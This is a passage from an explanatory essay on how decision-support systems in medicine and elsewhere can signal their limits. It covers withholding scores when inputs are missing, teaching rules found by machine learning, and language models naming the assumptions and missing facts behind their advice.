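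Once testing has shown where a system fails, software can enforce some of the conditions of use. For example, the Epic model can't predict accurately in the first hour without a blood count. A hospital could hide the score until the count arrives and display the reason, so that doctors don't have to remember this limitation. IDx-DR similarly rejects poor photographs. In both cases, the doctor knows what is missing and what to do about it, which makes the lack of advice much easier to interpret than if it were withheld based on a guess that the doctor would ignore it.

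Training has to cover the conditions that software can't check. When Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what an emergency display should include, 17 wanted the recommendation, but only three wanted information about how well the model performed and three about how it was developed. Yet a surgeon in the later experiment distrusted the recommendations because nobody had said how the system was trained. Doctors probably need these facts before their shift rather than while treating an injured child. Hanhart and Zohar propose teaching doctors where a system fails, but no trial has tested this yet.

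A rule learned beforehand can sometimes replace advice on individual cases. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) gives the example of experienced emergency physicians who have learned to order laboratory tests as early as possible. The rule is simple, but doctors can take years to discover it because so many other things affect how long a patient waits.

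Bastani and colleagues developed a method for finding such rules in records of people's work. It first trains a program to do the task very well, then searches for the single tip, of the form "if this condition holds, do that", that should improve people's results the most. That tip may not address their most frequent mistake.

An experiment tested the tips on online participants who ran a virtual kitchen, assigning jobs to workers with different skills. In one version, the chef left after two rounds, so players had to unlearn their old strategy. Players who received the tip did better than those who received none or a tip chosen by a simpler method. They also went beyond the tip's literal meaning as they gained experience, which suggests they understood why it worked.

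People have to judge a tip only once, and they can test it over many decisions. But they must still notice the exceptions themselves, which brings all the difficulties of the broken-leg problem. The method works best where good practice fits into a short rule, as it did in this game. Tips such as "if the photograph is blurred, read it yourself" might also help people use automated advice. Reicherts and colleagues mention work by Mozannar and others that describes in plain language when to rely on a system.

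### What a language model can say about its own advice

A language model can state some of the limits of its advice in its answer. Suppose the cautious 40-year-old asks how to invest her savings and forgets to mention the house she wants to buy in two years. The model could answer that its suggestion assumes she won't need the money for ten years, and that she should keep it in a savings account if she will need it sooner. She may be unable to judge investment advice, but she can easily check that assumption against her own plans.

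A system that advises doctors could list the facts it used, the facts it looked for in a patient's records and did not find, and the one fact most likely to change its recommendation. For example, a doctor who sees "no information about earlier bleeding" beside a recommendation for an anticoagulant immediately knows to check whether the patient has a history of bleeding.

Such statements help only if there are few of them. A model that lists 15 missing facts under every answer gives its reader 15 more things to judge, and most people will soon skip the list. The cost-benefit rule also applies here. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the saver needs her money soon, that the wrong investment would then lose her 100 units, and that the effort of considering the question is equivalent to losing 10 units. Asking has an expected gain of 20 if she answers correctly, which is more than the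 10 units of effort, so the model should ask. If the chance were 5 percent, the expected gain would be only 5, and the model should leave the question out.

Direct evidence that naming missing facts improves decisions is hard to find. The closest test is the investment experiment by Reicherts and colleagues, where comments on participants' own reasoning led to slightly better outcomes than direct recommendations. But the researchers designed the comments to address points people had raised, not to ask about facts they had left out. A proper test would give people a decisive fact they had no obvious reason to mention, and compare answers that include a question about it with answers that don't.

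There are also reasons to expect mixed results. A model's explanation may cite a fact that had no effect on its answer, or list something as missing when it is on page 200 of the file. Its questions are also most likely to cover things that usually matter, such as age, income or allergies. They are least likely to cover an unusual fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, which is the kind a person most needs to add. Someone who has answered all the questions may wrongly conclude that nothing important is missing.
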